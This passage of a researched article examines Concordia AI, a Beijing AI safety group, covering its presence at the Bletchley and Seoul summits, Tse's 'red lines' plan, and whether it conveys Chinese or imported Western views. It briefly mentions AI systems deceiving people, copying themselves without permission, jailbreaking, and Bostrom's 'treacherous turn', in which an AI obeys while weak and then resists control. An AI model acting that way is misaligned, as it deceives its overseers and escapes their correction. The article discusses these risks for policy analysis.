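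The roundtable Zeng chaired, on sudden and unexpected advances in AI, took a more cautious view of open release. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the discussion, acknowledging that openness helps research but warning that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it is openly available. The British organisers discussed the main points with each chair before publishing them but did not attribute any to a speaker, so the warning may or may not have been Zeng's own.

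### What an invitation meant

Tse attended the Bletchley Park summit as a guest of the British government. Officials from 27 foreign governments were also there, as were people from 40 companies and industry bodies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Half of those 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The summit gave Tse, who headed a small organisation in Beijing, an unusual chance to meet the people who built frontier models and those who might regulate them.

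It also gave him a chance to speak. The British organisers described the first day as an open conversation across disciplines, and civil society groups were there to contribute. But the British invitation did not authorise Tse to speak for China, which was the role of Wu's delegation. Xinhua's report on the delegation's work does not mention Concordia AI.

Tse had no formal part in the declaration either. The signatories were countries and the European Union, and a note under the list extends the word "countries" only to international organisations. The signatories agreed on the text on the first day, so officials had probably settled most of the wording before the guests arrived. Concordia AI attended the summit where China signed the declaration, but it did not sign or negotiate anything and has not claimed to.

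### What Tse did there

Very little is on record about what Tse did at the two-day summit, including whether he attended both days. He told Carnegie Council in May 2024 that he had been there in person and was "very glad" to see so many countries sign. Concordia AI wrote in its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, that he shared the report's first edition with other attendees, but did not specify which ones.

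Nobody has published a list of who sat at which roundtable, apart from the chairs, and no source attributes any remark at Bletchley Park to Tse. He might have chosen the session on loss of control, which was closest to Concordia AI's work, or the one on international cooperation, his subject since 2018. The summaries of both contain points he would probably have agreed with, though many other guests could have made them. In the first, participants considered whether some frontier development might need greater restrictions or even a pause. In the second, they thought it necessary to work together "where political systems and national frameworks differ".

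In the newsletter issue that reported on the summit, Concordia AI told readers that it would "share additional insights in a follow-up article". The next issue, published in late November, did not contain that article, but its reading list linked to one by Henshall.

The nearest known substitute is an opinion article that Tse wrote with Jason Zhou and Kwan Yee Ng, *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China*, which The Diplomat published in February 2024, three months after the summit. They noted that Wu had shared a stage with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, and that China and the United States had both signed the declaration. Both facts were already public, and they did not describe anything Tse had seen or said at the summit.

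They treated the summit mainly as a starting point, arguing that governments now broadly agreed on the risks and should move on to joint measures. They wanted the coming summits to consider which safety standards had to be international and which each country could set for itself. They also asked how to govern the open release of frontier models and whether developers could agree on when to slow down or pause.

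The last two questions had come up at the Bletchley roundtables, so Tse may have got them there. But they were also common topics in AI policy by then, and his co-authors could have found them in the published summaries.

The article was more specific about what China and the United States could learn from each other. Two American senators had proposed a national oversight body, licences for AI systems and compulsory reports of safety incidents, and Chinese experts had put similar provisions in a draft AI law. The article suggested that officials compare such rules in detail, as Singapore and the United States had already done with theirs. This modest proposal is more practical than asking rivals to agree on a pause, but it assumes that similar wording leads to similar enforcement, which is doubtful when one text is a proposal by two senators and the other a draft by scholars.

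### Why Britain invited Concordia AI

The British government has not explained why it chose Concordia AI. The closest thing to an explanation comes from Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit. In early October he wrote that there would be only about 100 guests because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused discussion. He expected a rough split between ministers, heads of AI companies, and academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). That describes the mix of guests but not how the organisers chose between organisations.

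Concordia AI is unlikely to have been invited because of its English report. The report came out almost three weeks after Clifford's post, by which time the organisers must have chosen most of their guests. They could have seen a draft, but nobody has said they did.

Tse's connections are a better explanation. At least five organisations on the British list already knew him from his earlier work: GovAI, the Partnership on AI, Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute. Any of them could have recommended him, though none is known to have done so.

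The organisers may also have had few alternatives. If they wanted someone from Chinese civil society who worked on frontier AI and could join a technical discussion in English, Tse was an obvious choice. Both explanations could be true, since a person with many Western contacts would also be the easiest for British officials to find.

There is no evidence that Concordia AI helped to bring the Chinese government to the summit. Tse told Carnegie Council that its public case for inviting China was that the main powers should discuss frontier risks together and try to agree on a shared statement. The outcome matched this closely, but other people wanted the same thing. GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* reports a discussion in which several participants called the summit a rare opportunity to include China, which was likely to be left out of bodies such as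 the G7. One participant disagreed and thought China's presence could make the meeting less productive. The discussion also produced a list of useful outcomes, including consensus statements.

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, publicly defended inviting China by saying that a serious AI strategy had to try to engage all the leading AI powers. Beijing had its own reason to accept, because Xi's new initiative needed an international audience. A private organisation might have reassured officials on either side, but Concordia AI has never said that it did so.

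Concordia AI's silence is weak evidence that it had no such role. Another guest, the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, described itself in *AISN #28*, a review of its year, as one of the main technical advisers on the summit's science track. Concordia AI listed its briefings and press coverage in the 2024 report and would have had good reason to mention a similar role. But an organisation in Beijing might prefer not to advertise that it had advised a foreign government about China.

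### From Bletchley to Seoul

The countries at the Bletchley Park summit asked for a scientific report on the risks of frontier AI, and Yoshua Bengio led the writing. Ng later joined the writing group, which gave Concordia AI a part in drafting the report. It is not known whether Tse's attendance at the summit influenced Ng's selection.

The next summit took place in Seoul in May 2024, and an invitation was harder to get. In its account of the event, Concordia AI wrote that it was one of 10 academic and civil society organisations invited. The UK government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has nine names in that category. The tenth may be the Technology Innovation Institute, which the UK listed as academic for Bletchley Park but as a company for Seoul.

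Only six of the 46 academic and civil society organisations at Bletchley Park appear under the same heading for Seoul, including Concordia AI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. GovAI, Open Philanthropy and the Partnership on AI are not on the Seoul list at all. The Seoul invitation is better evidence of Concordia AI's standing than the first, because the organisers had cut the category to about a fifth of its former size. Concordia AI also took part in the third summit, in France in February 2025.

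In Seoul, Tse's words are on record. He spoke in a session for ministers, and Concordia AI published a lightly edited transcript. He began with the uncertainty about how AI would develop and argued for the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a grave danger before they have proof of it. He therefore wanted countries to agree on "red lines", which he defined as risks that the international community might find intolerable. His plan had three parts:

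1. **Define the red lines.** Governments could start from the dangers in the Bletchley Declaration and from five red lines that Chinese and Western scientists had recently agreed on in Beijing. Those included AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves without permission. Tse also asked Bengio's team to cover the misuse of AI in chemistry as well as biology.
2. **Test for early warnings.** An international network would check models in every major centre of AI development, so that a country would know if a system anywhere was close to a red line.
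3. **Prepare a response.** If a model crossed a set threshold, agreed procedures would begin. Developers might have to do more safety research or keep the system under human supervision until they had shown that it was safe.

The plan sets out the order of the steps but leaves out the hardest decisions. Tse did not say where the thresholds should be, who would judge that a model had crossed one, or what would happen if a government refused to respond. An early-warning network would also need American and Chinese laboratories to let outsiders examine their best models, or at least to trust each other's results. He could hardly have settled all this in a short speech to ministers, but without those decisions the red lines would be no more binding than the declaration he asked them to reaffirm.

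He used China as an example to show that such a network was possible. He told the ministers that a government-affiliated think tank and two state-funded laboratories were already testing models for threats such as cyberattacks and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Academic groups were studying whether models could act on their own or help with dangerous chemistry and biology.

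The example was accurate but somewhat generous. Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests included more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological harm, cyberattacks and malware. But Concordia AI's own report, published on 14 May, found that projects at China's influential industry associations still dealt mainly with forbidden content and data security. Tse did not mention this to the ministers.

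## Did it represent Chinese views or import Western ones?

In Seoul, Tse described Chinese safety tests to foreign ministers and asked them to build on red lines that Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on. The ministers could have seen him as a guide to expert opinion in China, or as someone based in Beijing who was repeating ideas he had learned in Oxford. How much weight his words deserved depended on which view was more accurate.

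### Concordia AI's own case

Concordia AI holds that Chinese experts and officials already cared about severe AI risks and that foreigners had failed to notice. According to the summary of its 2023 report, reproduced in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, international understanding of Chinese thinking on the subject "remains limited". Carnegie Council introduced its 2024 interview with Ng and Tse, *The State of AI Safety in China*, by describing safety work there as "much more advanced" than people generally appreciated.

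Tse made the political point more sharply in a 2025 article for Time magazine, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* He attacked an argument he had heard in American policy and technology circles, that because China doesn't care about AI safety, America can't either. He replied that Xi Jinping had chaired a Politburo study session on AI that April and warned of "unprecedented" risks. China's national emergency plan now listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators had taken more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products off the market, and the number of Chinese papers on frontier safety had more than doubled in a year.

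Some items on this list are better evidence than others. The regulators' safety assessments come from China's 2023 rules on generative AI, and Singer and colleagues found that the assessments mainly serve to keep out politically sensitive content. A product could break the rules without being dangerous in the sense Tse meant. The emergency plan and the research papers are more relevant. Still, Tse only had to refute the claim that China does not care at all, which is much easier than showing that its leaders share his worries.

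People outside Concordia AI had also complained that foreigners knew little about Chinese thinking on AI. Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* says that hardly any of the Chinese philosophers' debates on AI had reached Western-language media. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls the assumption that China has no conversation about AI risk "quite silly", partly because many younger Chinese researchers follow the arguments on X and other foreign platforms.

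That last observation only partly supports Concordia AI's case. If young Chinese researchers were reading the same posts as their counterparts in San Francisco, foreigners had overlooked them, but their concern was hardly a separate Chinese tradition.

### Lao Mein's case

The opposing view comes from a Chinese writer using the name Lao Mein, who published two posts in April and May 2023 on LessWrong, an American forum where people had argued about AI risk long before ChatGPT. Lao Mein had worked at small companies, hoped to move into AI safety and wanted the field to succeed.

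In the first post, Lao Mein wrote that Anyuan (Concordia AI's Chinese name) was the only significant AI safety group in China and that it did only field-building. Lao Mein had also looked through the forums for Chinese effective altruists and people interested in AI safety, and found mostly expatriates and people living abroad, who wrote largely in English and repeated or translated Western concepts. Lao Mein could not see a field in China, although Chinese effective altruists had been trying to build one for more than five years.

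In the post, Lao Mein was just as sceptical about signs of official or academic concern. Lao Mein argued that Chinese scientists knew which phrases would please Western colleagues, so a sentence expressing worry in a Peking University paper did not mean that Chinese intellectuals took the matter seriously. Lao Mein also dismissed a recent Chinese guideline on AI, which had encouraged some Western readers, as public relations, and thought Beijing more likely saw AI as a threat to stability that it could regulate at home.

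Lao Mein's remark about repeating Western concepts was about the forums, not specifically Anyuan. But the second post, *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, described the whole field as a "toe-hold" that depended on expatriate effective altruists, and Tse had led the effective altruist community in the Chinese-speaking world. Lao Mein guessed that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety and that most of them belonged to this group.

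This was a problem because altruism itself put people off. In the discussion under the first post, Lao Mein explained that working extra hard at one's job earned respect in China, while volunteering for a charity looked naive. A commenter on the second post suggested that this was because many families remembered being cheated by people who claimed to be morally superior. AI safety didn't have this problem. When Lao Mein raised it with colleagues, they found it interesting and said they would consider working on it for a company that paid well.

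Lao Mein therefore proposed, as an alternative to field-building, that a funder hire good researchers at high salaries to do technical work that other scientists could easily recognise, such as interpretability. The salaries would give the subject prestige, the researchers would tell their friends, and expert opinion would begin to shift. Policy might follow, because the government listens to experts. Lao Mein's gut feeling was that ten graduates doing technical alignment in Shanghai would do more to build the field than ten expatriates employed as field-builders in Beijing.

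Several readers, including Haoxing Du, disagreed. One objected that the first post contained practically no evidence, for instance from Chinese newspapers, and very little argument. The complaint is fair, because the post made many factual claims. Another reader, who had done business in China, accepted most of the post but thought that China's leaders, many of them engineers, might be more open to a technical case than Western politicians were. Lao Mein fully agreed with that comment and made a similar point in the second post. A critic then asked why leaders who took ideas seriously would ignore a well-argued warning from an American president. Lao Mein replied that they would ask Chinese experts, who were not yet worried.

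One person replied that the lack of safety work in China was due almost entirely to the language barrier. If that were true, translating and explaining would have been the right job for a small organisation.

Some of Lao Mein's claims look weaker in hindsight. The guideline was probably the draft of the generative AI rules, which the government completed that July and then enforced, so it was more than public relations. Lao Mein was right, though, that it had little to do with losing control of AI. In the first post, Lao Mein also counted only one Chinese group doing technical alignment, whereas Concordia AI listed 13 research groups six months later. Much of the gap exists because Concordia AI's list covered frontier safety more broadly. But groups at Peking University and Tianjin University published long surveys of alignment that autumn, so Lao Mein had almost certainly missed some people.

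The prescription has held up better. China's safety research grew, and much of the growth came from institutions that could pay researchers. Shanghai AI Laboratory now has one of the country's largest and best clusters of safety research, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. BAAI, by contrast, has not produced much safety research, despite Huang Tiejun's warnings and its own 2023 alignment forum.

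### Where the worry came from

Some Chinese thinkers were writing about superintelligence before Concordia AI existed, and not all of them had taken their conclusions from the West.

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is the clearest case. Tse quoted him in January 2019, so his long essay on AI must be older than that. Ding, in *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, wrote that he had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay, and that a professor of political philosophy then told him Zhao was very influential in China. Zhao began with four nearer worries: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, people's growing estrangement from one another, and AI weapons. He then treated superintelligence as an existential risk and set conditions for making it safe:

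- People would need practically unlimited energy, for example from very efficient solar power, so that they and the machines would not have to compete for resources.
- The system would need a kind of built-in bomb that destroyed it if it tried to change its own program.
- The world would need a new politics, based on Zhao's idea of *tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven"), a political order that includes everyone.

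Alignment researchers would recognise the second condition as an attempt to prevent a machine from rewriting its own goals, and would probably doubt that a bomb could stop a superintelligence. The third has no close equivalent in their work. They mostly ask how developers can give a machine good goals, while Zhao thought safety also required a different relationship between states. He may well have taken the idea of superintelligence from Western writers, but *tianxia* was his own long-standing project. He later wrote a book on AI, published in Beijing in 2022, which Xuejian Zhou reviewed in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*.

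Other Chinese philosophers considered the same danger but were more optimistic. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), Han Shuifa (2019), a professor at Peking University, accepted that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even eliminate people, but criticised the defeatism he saw in popular opinion. He argued that people were also using technology to improve their own minds and bodies, and should now guide their own evolution deliberately.

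An earlier essay, *"强人工智能"将如何改变世界* ("How 'Strong AI' Will Change the World", 2016), rejected the danger altogether. It discussed Stuart Russell's proposal to turn human values into code, and replied that machines such as AlphaGo are tools, which can only get out of control in the way that an aeroplane, a dam or a nuclear plant can. The real danger, it argued, was that a few people would use the technology to damage others' freedom and dignity in more convenient and less visible ways. Chinese readers could therefore read both Russell's argument and a reply to it in Chinese four years before *Human Compatible* was published in China.

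Among scientists, Huang had the longest record. In January 2015 he published an article asking whether people could build a "superbrain". He saw no fundamental obstacle and was mostly hopeful, imagining that such a mind might be less narrow than ours and that people might merge with it. But he admitted it was too early to know whether they would meet angels or devils. He ended with a line from Alan Turing, which he translated into Classical Chinese. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out in English the year before, so Huang may have known of it, but Bostrom did not share his optimism or his interest in copying the brain.

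In 2018 Chinese computer scientists were arguing about AGI among themselves. Zhou Zhihua, whose warning against "strong AI" Tse later quoted in Puerto Rico, published his views in the bulletin of the China Computer Federation, and Huang replied in the next issue with "Different views on artificial general intelligence". Huang and his colleagues later wrote that Zhou's side advised against active research on AGI because of its dangers, while Huang thought that nobody could stop the evolution of intelligence and that people should not settle for weak AI.

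That account is in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), the article by Huang, Gao Wen and five colleagues that Concordia AI's analyst described to a Western audience in 2022. It is the most important document on where these ideas originated, and it contains evidence for both Chinese and Western origins.

Of the paper's 23 references, 14 are to works in Chinese, including Huang's 2015 article and both sides of the 2018 exchange. The first two sources of risk it lists, models that nobody can explain and unreliable algorithms or hardware, were already familiar subjects in Chinese research. The third, a conscious machine that people cannot control, draws on Huang's work on computers modelled on the brain. Most Western alignment researchers would describe the problem differently, and they usually argue that a machine could be dangerous whether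 or not it is conscious.

When the writers turned to catastrophe, however, they relied heavily on Bostrom. They took from him the "treacherous turn", the moment when an AI that obeyed people while it was weak becomes strong enough to stop. They also took his four ways of giving a superintelligence safe motives:

- writing down rules or goals for it (direct specification)
- limiting its ambitions (domesticity)
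- starting with an agent whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent (augmentation)
- giving it a procedure for working out the right standards for itself (indirect normativity)

They went through the weaknesses of these methods much as Bostrom had. A machine told to make people smile, for example, might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. They also reached a conclusion close to his, that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe. Sheehan considers these arguments "not especially novel" and thinks the article matters because of Gao's influence.

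The borrowing was sometimes clumsy. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that the article calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give machines human values, then says in the next paragraph that only a complete simulation of the human brain would work. The article's writers seem to have been collecting ideas more than developing a research programme.

Concordia AI, a small consultancy, was about a year old when the article came out, and Huang had been thinking about superintelligence for at least six years. He and Gao did not need Concordia to introduce them to Bostrom's work. Western ideas had shaped Chinese concern, but Chinese scientists had found many of those ideas through their own reading.

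In a 2022 speech, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when robots became about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost control of neural networks that were still rudimentary. By "control" he meant being able to explain a system and rely on it. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he had a commercial reason to stress the problem. But his idea of lost control came from decades of Chinese work on reliable machines and owed little to Bostrom.

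### Whose views were they?

The experts Concordia AI quoted abroad were well connected. As of August 2024, Gao was the only scientist who had led one of the Politburo's study sessions on AI. Xi had sent Andrew Yao a public letter of praise. In 2023, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used nearly the same words about human control that Xue Lan's committee had used in 2021, which suggests that ideas from this circle could reach China's top leaders.

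Sheehan did not think Xi's initiative and China's signature at Bletchley Park proved that the leadership was seriously worried. Chinese officials had often said they feared exclusion from international rule-making, and signing the declaration helped China stay involved without taking on any binding duties.

Yao and three other prominent Chinese computer scientists signed the Ditchley Park statement of October 2023 with Western colleagues. The signatories called for coordinated global action to keep "uncontrolled frontier AI development" from "posing unacceptable risks to humanity". The four Chinese signatures show that some serious Chinese scientists were worried. But the organisers had brought together people who already took the subject seriously, so the signatures don't show what most Chinese computer scientists thought. The same applies to the Chinese academics and business leaders who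 signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction that May.

Collecting more statements does not solve the problem. Wasil and Durgin (2024) gathered public statements by leading technical and policy figures in the United States and China, and found that experts in both countries were concerned about AGI. They did their own search, so their findings are useful independent support for Concordia AI's account. But their sample, like Concordia AI's, favoured people who had chosen to speak about advanced AI.

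Even the leading figures disagreed. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the new head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, wanted an urgent shift of effort towards safety. Huang had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but by 2025 he preferred faster work on defences, saying that one should build stronger shields and not blunt the spear. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that some experts may also have spoken up partly for the prestige of joining a worldwide group of far-sighted scientists, especially if they came to the subject late and had little to say about it.

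Public opinion is harder to measure. Concordia AI admitted that the survey in its 2023 report was poor evidence. The 2024 edition put expert views and public opinion in separate sections, which at least kept readers from confusing the two. In 2025, Tse discussed the Chinese public's general optimism about AI and anxiety about jobs with The Cognitive Revolution. The 2023 report had left out unemployment. A foreign reader who knew China only through that report would have learned far more about Yao's fears than about those of ordinary Chinese people.

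Some Chinese academics also distrust the whole debate about doom. In *AI 时代的数智治理* ("Digital and Intelligent Governance in the Age of AI"), Chen Yun (2025) described a stand-off between a school that wants to accelerate AI and one devoted to "superalignment". Chen wanted to get beyond both technological utopia and stories of doomsday, and recommended a new humanism that drew on Eastern wisdom. Chen was criticizing these two schools, not Concordia AI, but the article shows that a Chinese critic can see alignment as one side of other people's dispute.

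Singer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the Chinese safety advocates, wrote in 2025 that the advocates were still a minority in a policy world concerned mainly with growth and competition. They were probably a smaller minority in 2023. Concordia AI represented some of the most influential people in Chinese AI, but not the field as a whole.

### What Concordia AI could say

An organisation in Beijing cannot write whatever it likes. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, sensible Chinese experts avoid contradicting the Communist Party's settled positions, and prominent ones may sometimes have to repeat an official message. They have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not yet settled. In 2023 the risks of AGI were still such a question, because the Politburo had mentioned them but had not set an official position.

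The same article finds it very unlikely that Chinese scientists' warnings are propaganda meant to make foreigners believe that China is careful. Its reason is that most of the statements it cites were made in Chinese, on Chinese platforms or at Chinese events, and nobody had promoted them in English.

This is a good defence of the scientists, but it does not work for Concordia AI, which did promote such statements in English. The evidence about Concordia AI's motives has to come from its own choices. Its frankness about the weaknesses of Chinese companies and industry bodies counts against the idea that it only wanted to flatter Beijing.

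Concordia AI said less about politics. In its newsletter, it discussed what the draft chatbot standard of October 2023 implied for testing models, but not whether the state should control political content at all. The 2023 report did not cover military AI. Both choices would have kept Concordia AI out of trouble in Beijing. But the British organisers of the Bletchley Park summit also concentrated on frontier risks, and many alignment researchers in California write about loss of control without mentioning censorship. Either legal caution or a Western idea of what counts as AI safety would have led to much the same omissions, so the omissions cannot show which one influenced Concordia AI.

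Funding raises the same difficulty. Since 2017, Chinese law has barred people and organisations in mainland China from taking funds from foreign non-profits that have not registered or filed their activities with the authorities. This may be one reason for a group like Concordia AI to sell services, though its accounts are not public and Tse has not given that explanation. But a consultant also has reason to be tactful about companies that might hire it.

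Its founder's background probably influenced the work more than any rule did. Tse came to the subject through Oxford and effective altruism, and his biography on SCAI's website still listed him as a GovAI affiliate in April 2025. He had been collecting Chinese statements about losing control of AI since at least 2019, so nobody had to tell him to look for them.

The Chinese government presumably liked foreigners to hear that China took AI safety seriously. That gave it and Concordia AI a common interest, but doesn't prove that one was working for the other. An official instruction or an undisclosed payment would be much better evidence.

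### Both at once

The English translation of the 2021 article ends with thanks to Tse, described there as the founding director of Concordia Consulting, and to four other contributors, including Kwan Yee Ng, Yawen Duan and Julia Chen. Concordia AI's people thus helped bring into English a Chinese article that drew heavily on Bostrom. The "treacherous turn" in it was both an idea from Oxford and a real concern of Chinese scientists.

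The translation was also faithful where a different word would have suited Concordia AI's argument better. The translators wrote "security" for *anquan* throughout, explaining in a note that choosing between "security" and "safety" each time would require too much subjective judgement. "Safety" would have made Huang and Gao sound much more like Western alignment researchers.

Concordia AI could both represent Chinese views and import Western ones, because whom a group speaks for is a separate question from where its ideas began. A group can accurately report the views of Chinese scientists who learned some of them from foreign books. It can also bring foreign lecturers to China to address an audience that already includes interested people, as Concordia AI did in 2022.

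Concordia AI could both represent Chinese views and import Western ones, unless it presented a foreign idea as Chinese when no Chinese expert held it or changed what the experts said to make it fit. The translation is evidence that it did not change what they said. Its selection of material is a subtler problem. A search for material on frontier risks, like the one Ng's team made, would be unlikely to turn up the 2016 essay, whose writers feared powerful people more than powerful machines. Their view was just as Chinese, but it would have been less useful to anyone preparing for Bletchley Park.

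Lao Mein and Concordia AI were also partly describing different people. Lao Mein wrote about the small community of people with jobs in AI safety and saw mainly effective altruists, while Concordia AI wrote about famous professors, few of whom worked on safety full-time. In early 2023, China's best-known computer scientists could be worried about AI even though a young engineer who shared their worry could find almost nowhere to work on it.

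### After 2023

Chinese institutions later took up these ideas, though that cannot prove what anyone believed in 2023. The best example is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Singer and colleagues studied through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. Its leaders launched it in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

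The idea of an AI safety institute came from abroad. Britain and the United States had announced the first ones at Bletchley Park. The first public sign of Chinese interest came at BAAI's conference in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists responded to comments by Max Tegmark, who had lectured in Concordia AI's series two years before, with enthusiasm for an institute of their own. Chinese institutions then competed for months to run it.

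The resulting association was Chinese in design. It is a network of existing bodies centred on Tsinghua, and by mid-2025 it had no visible staff or budget of its own. It was set up mainly to represent China abroad and, unlike the British institute, did not test models itself. The word order in its name depends on the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Fu Ying, the former vice-minister of foreign affairs, used an article about the launch to argue that openly released models can be safer because outsiders can spot their flaws. Her view conflicted with Yoshua Bengio's and suited the interests of Chinese developers, who release many such models.

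Singer and colleagues think the government supported the association mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. They credit the work to a group of well-connected Chinese experts. Concordia AI has a supporting role in their account, for convening safety discussions in China and for Ng's work on Bengio's report. The association soon became more visible in China too. At the 2025 World AI Conference, it hosted the event's first plenary on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, while Concordia AI held its own forum.

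Companies followed a similar path. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu AI was the only Chinese developer to sign a set of international safety commitments. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance later wrote a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. By then, Concordia AI had a senior advisory title on one of the alliance's committees, but there is no evidence that it drafted the commitments.

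The language of China's leaders has also changed. In July 2024, the Communist Party called for a system to oversee AI safety, in a passage that also covered food, medicines and biological threats. Sheehan inferred from this placement that the Party was thinking of large-scale dangers to the public, not forbidden content. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang described international competition over AI as a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people neglect. Concordia AI noted in its newsletter that top officials seldom use the term, and that its use in finance had tended to accompany concrete government action.

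By September 2026, China's AI regulator was naming loss of control as a risk. There is less evidence that the government supports slowing AI down. In February 2026, the state newspaper China Daily ran an opinion article on superintelligence, published elsewhere as "Better slow than sorry". It said that safety must come first and that developers should not lower safeguards to preserve a model's abilities. Its publication in a state newspaper shows that the view is acceptable, but doesn't show that the government has adopted it.

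Tse's more recent advisory posts in China suggest that institutions there now see him as more than someone who relays foreign ideas. The posts also give him more to lose if he criticises those institutions.

The most recent test of his position came in October 2026, when a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. Drawing on Politico's reporting, Maxwell (2026) writes in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that the group also met technology companies in New York and Washington. One subject was whether countries could coordinate to slow development of more powerful systems. Ng said the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same. Concordia AI could describe Chinese experts'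 views on this, but only the Chinese government could answer the question.
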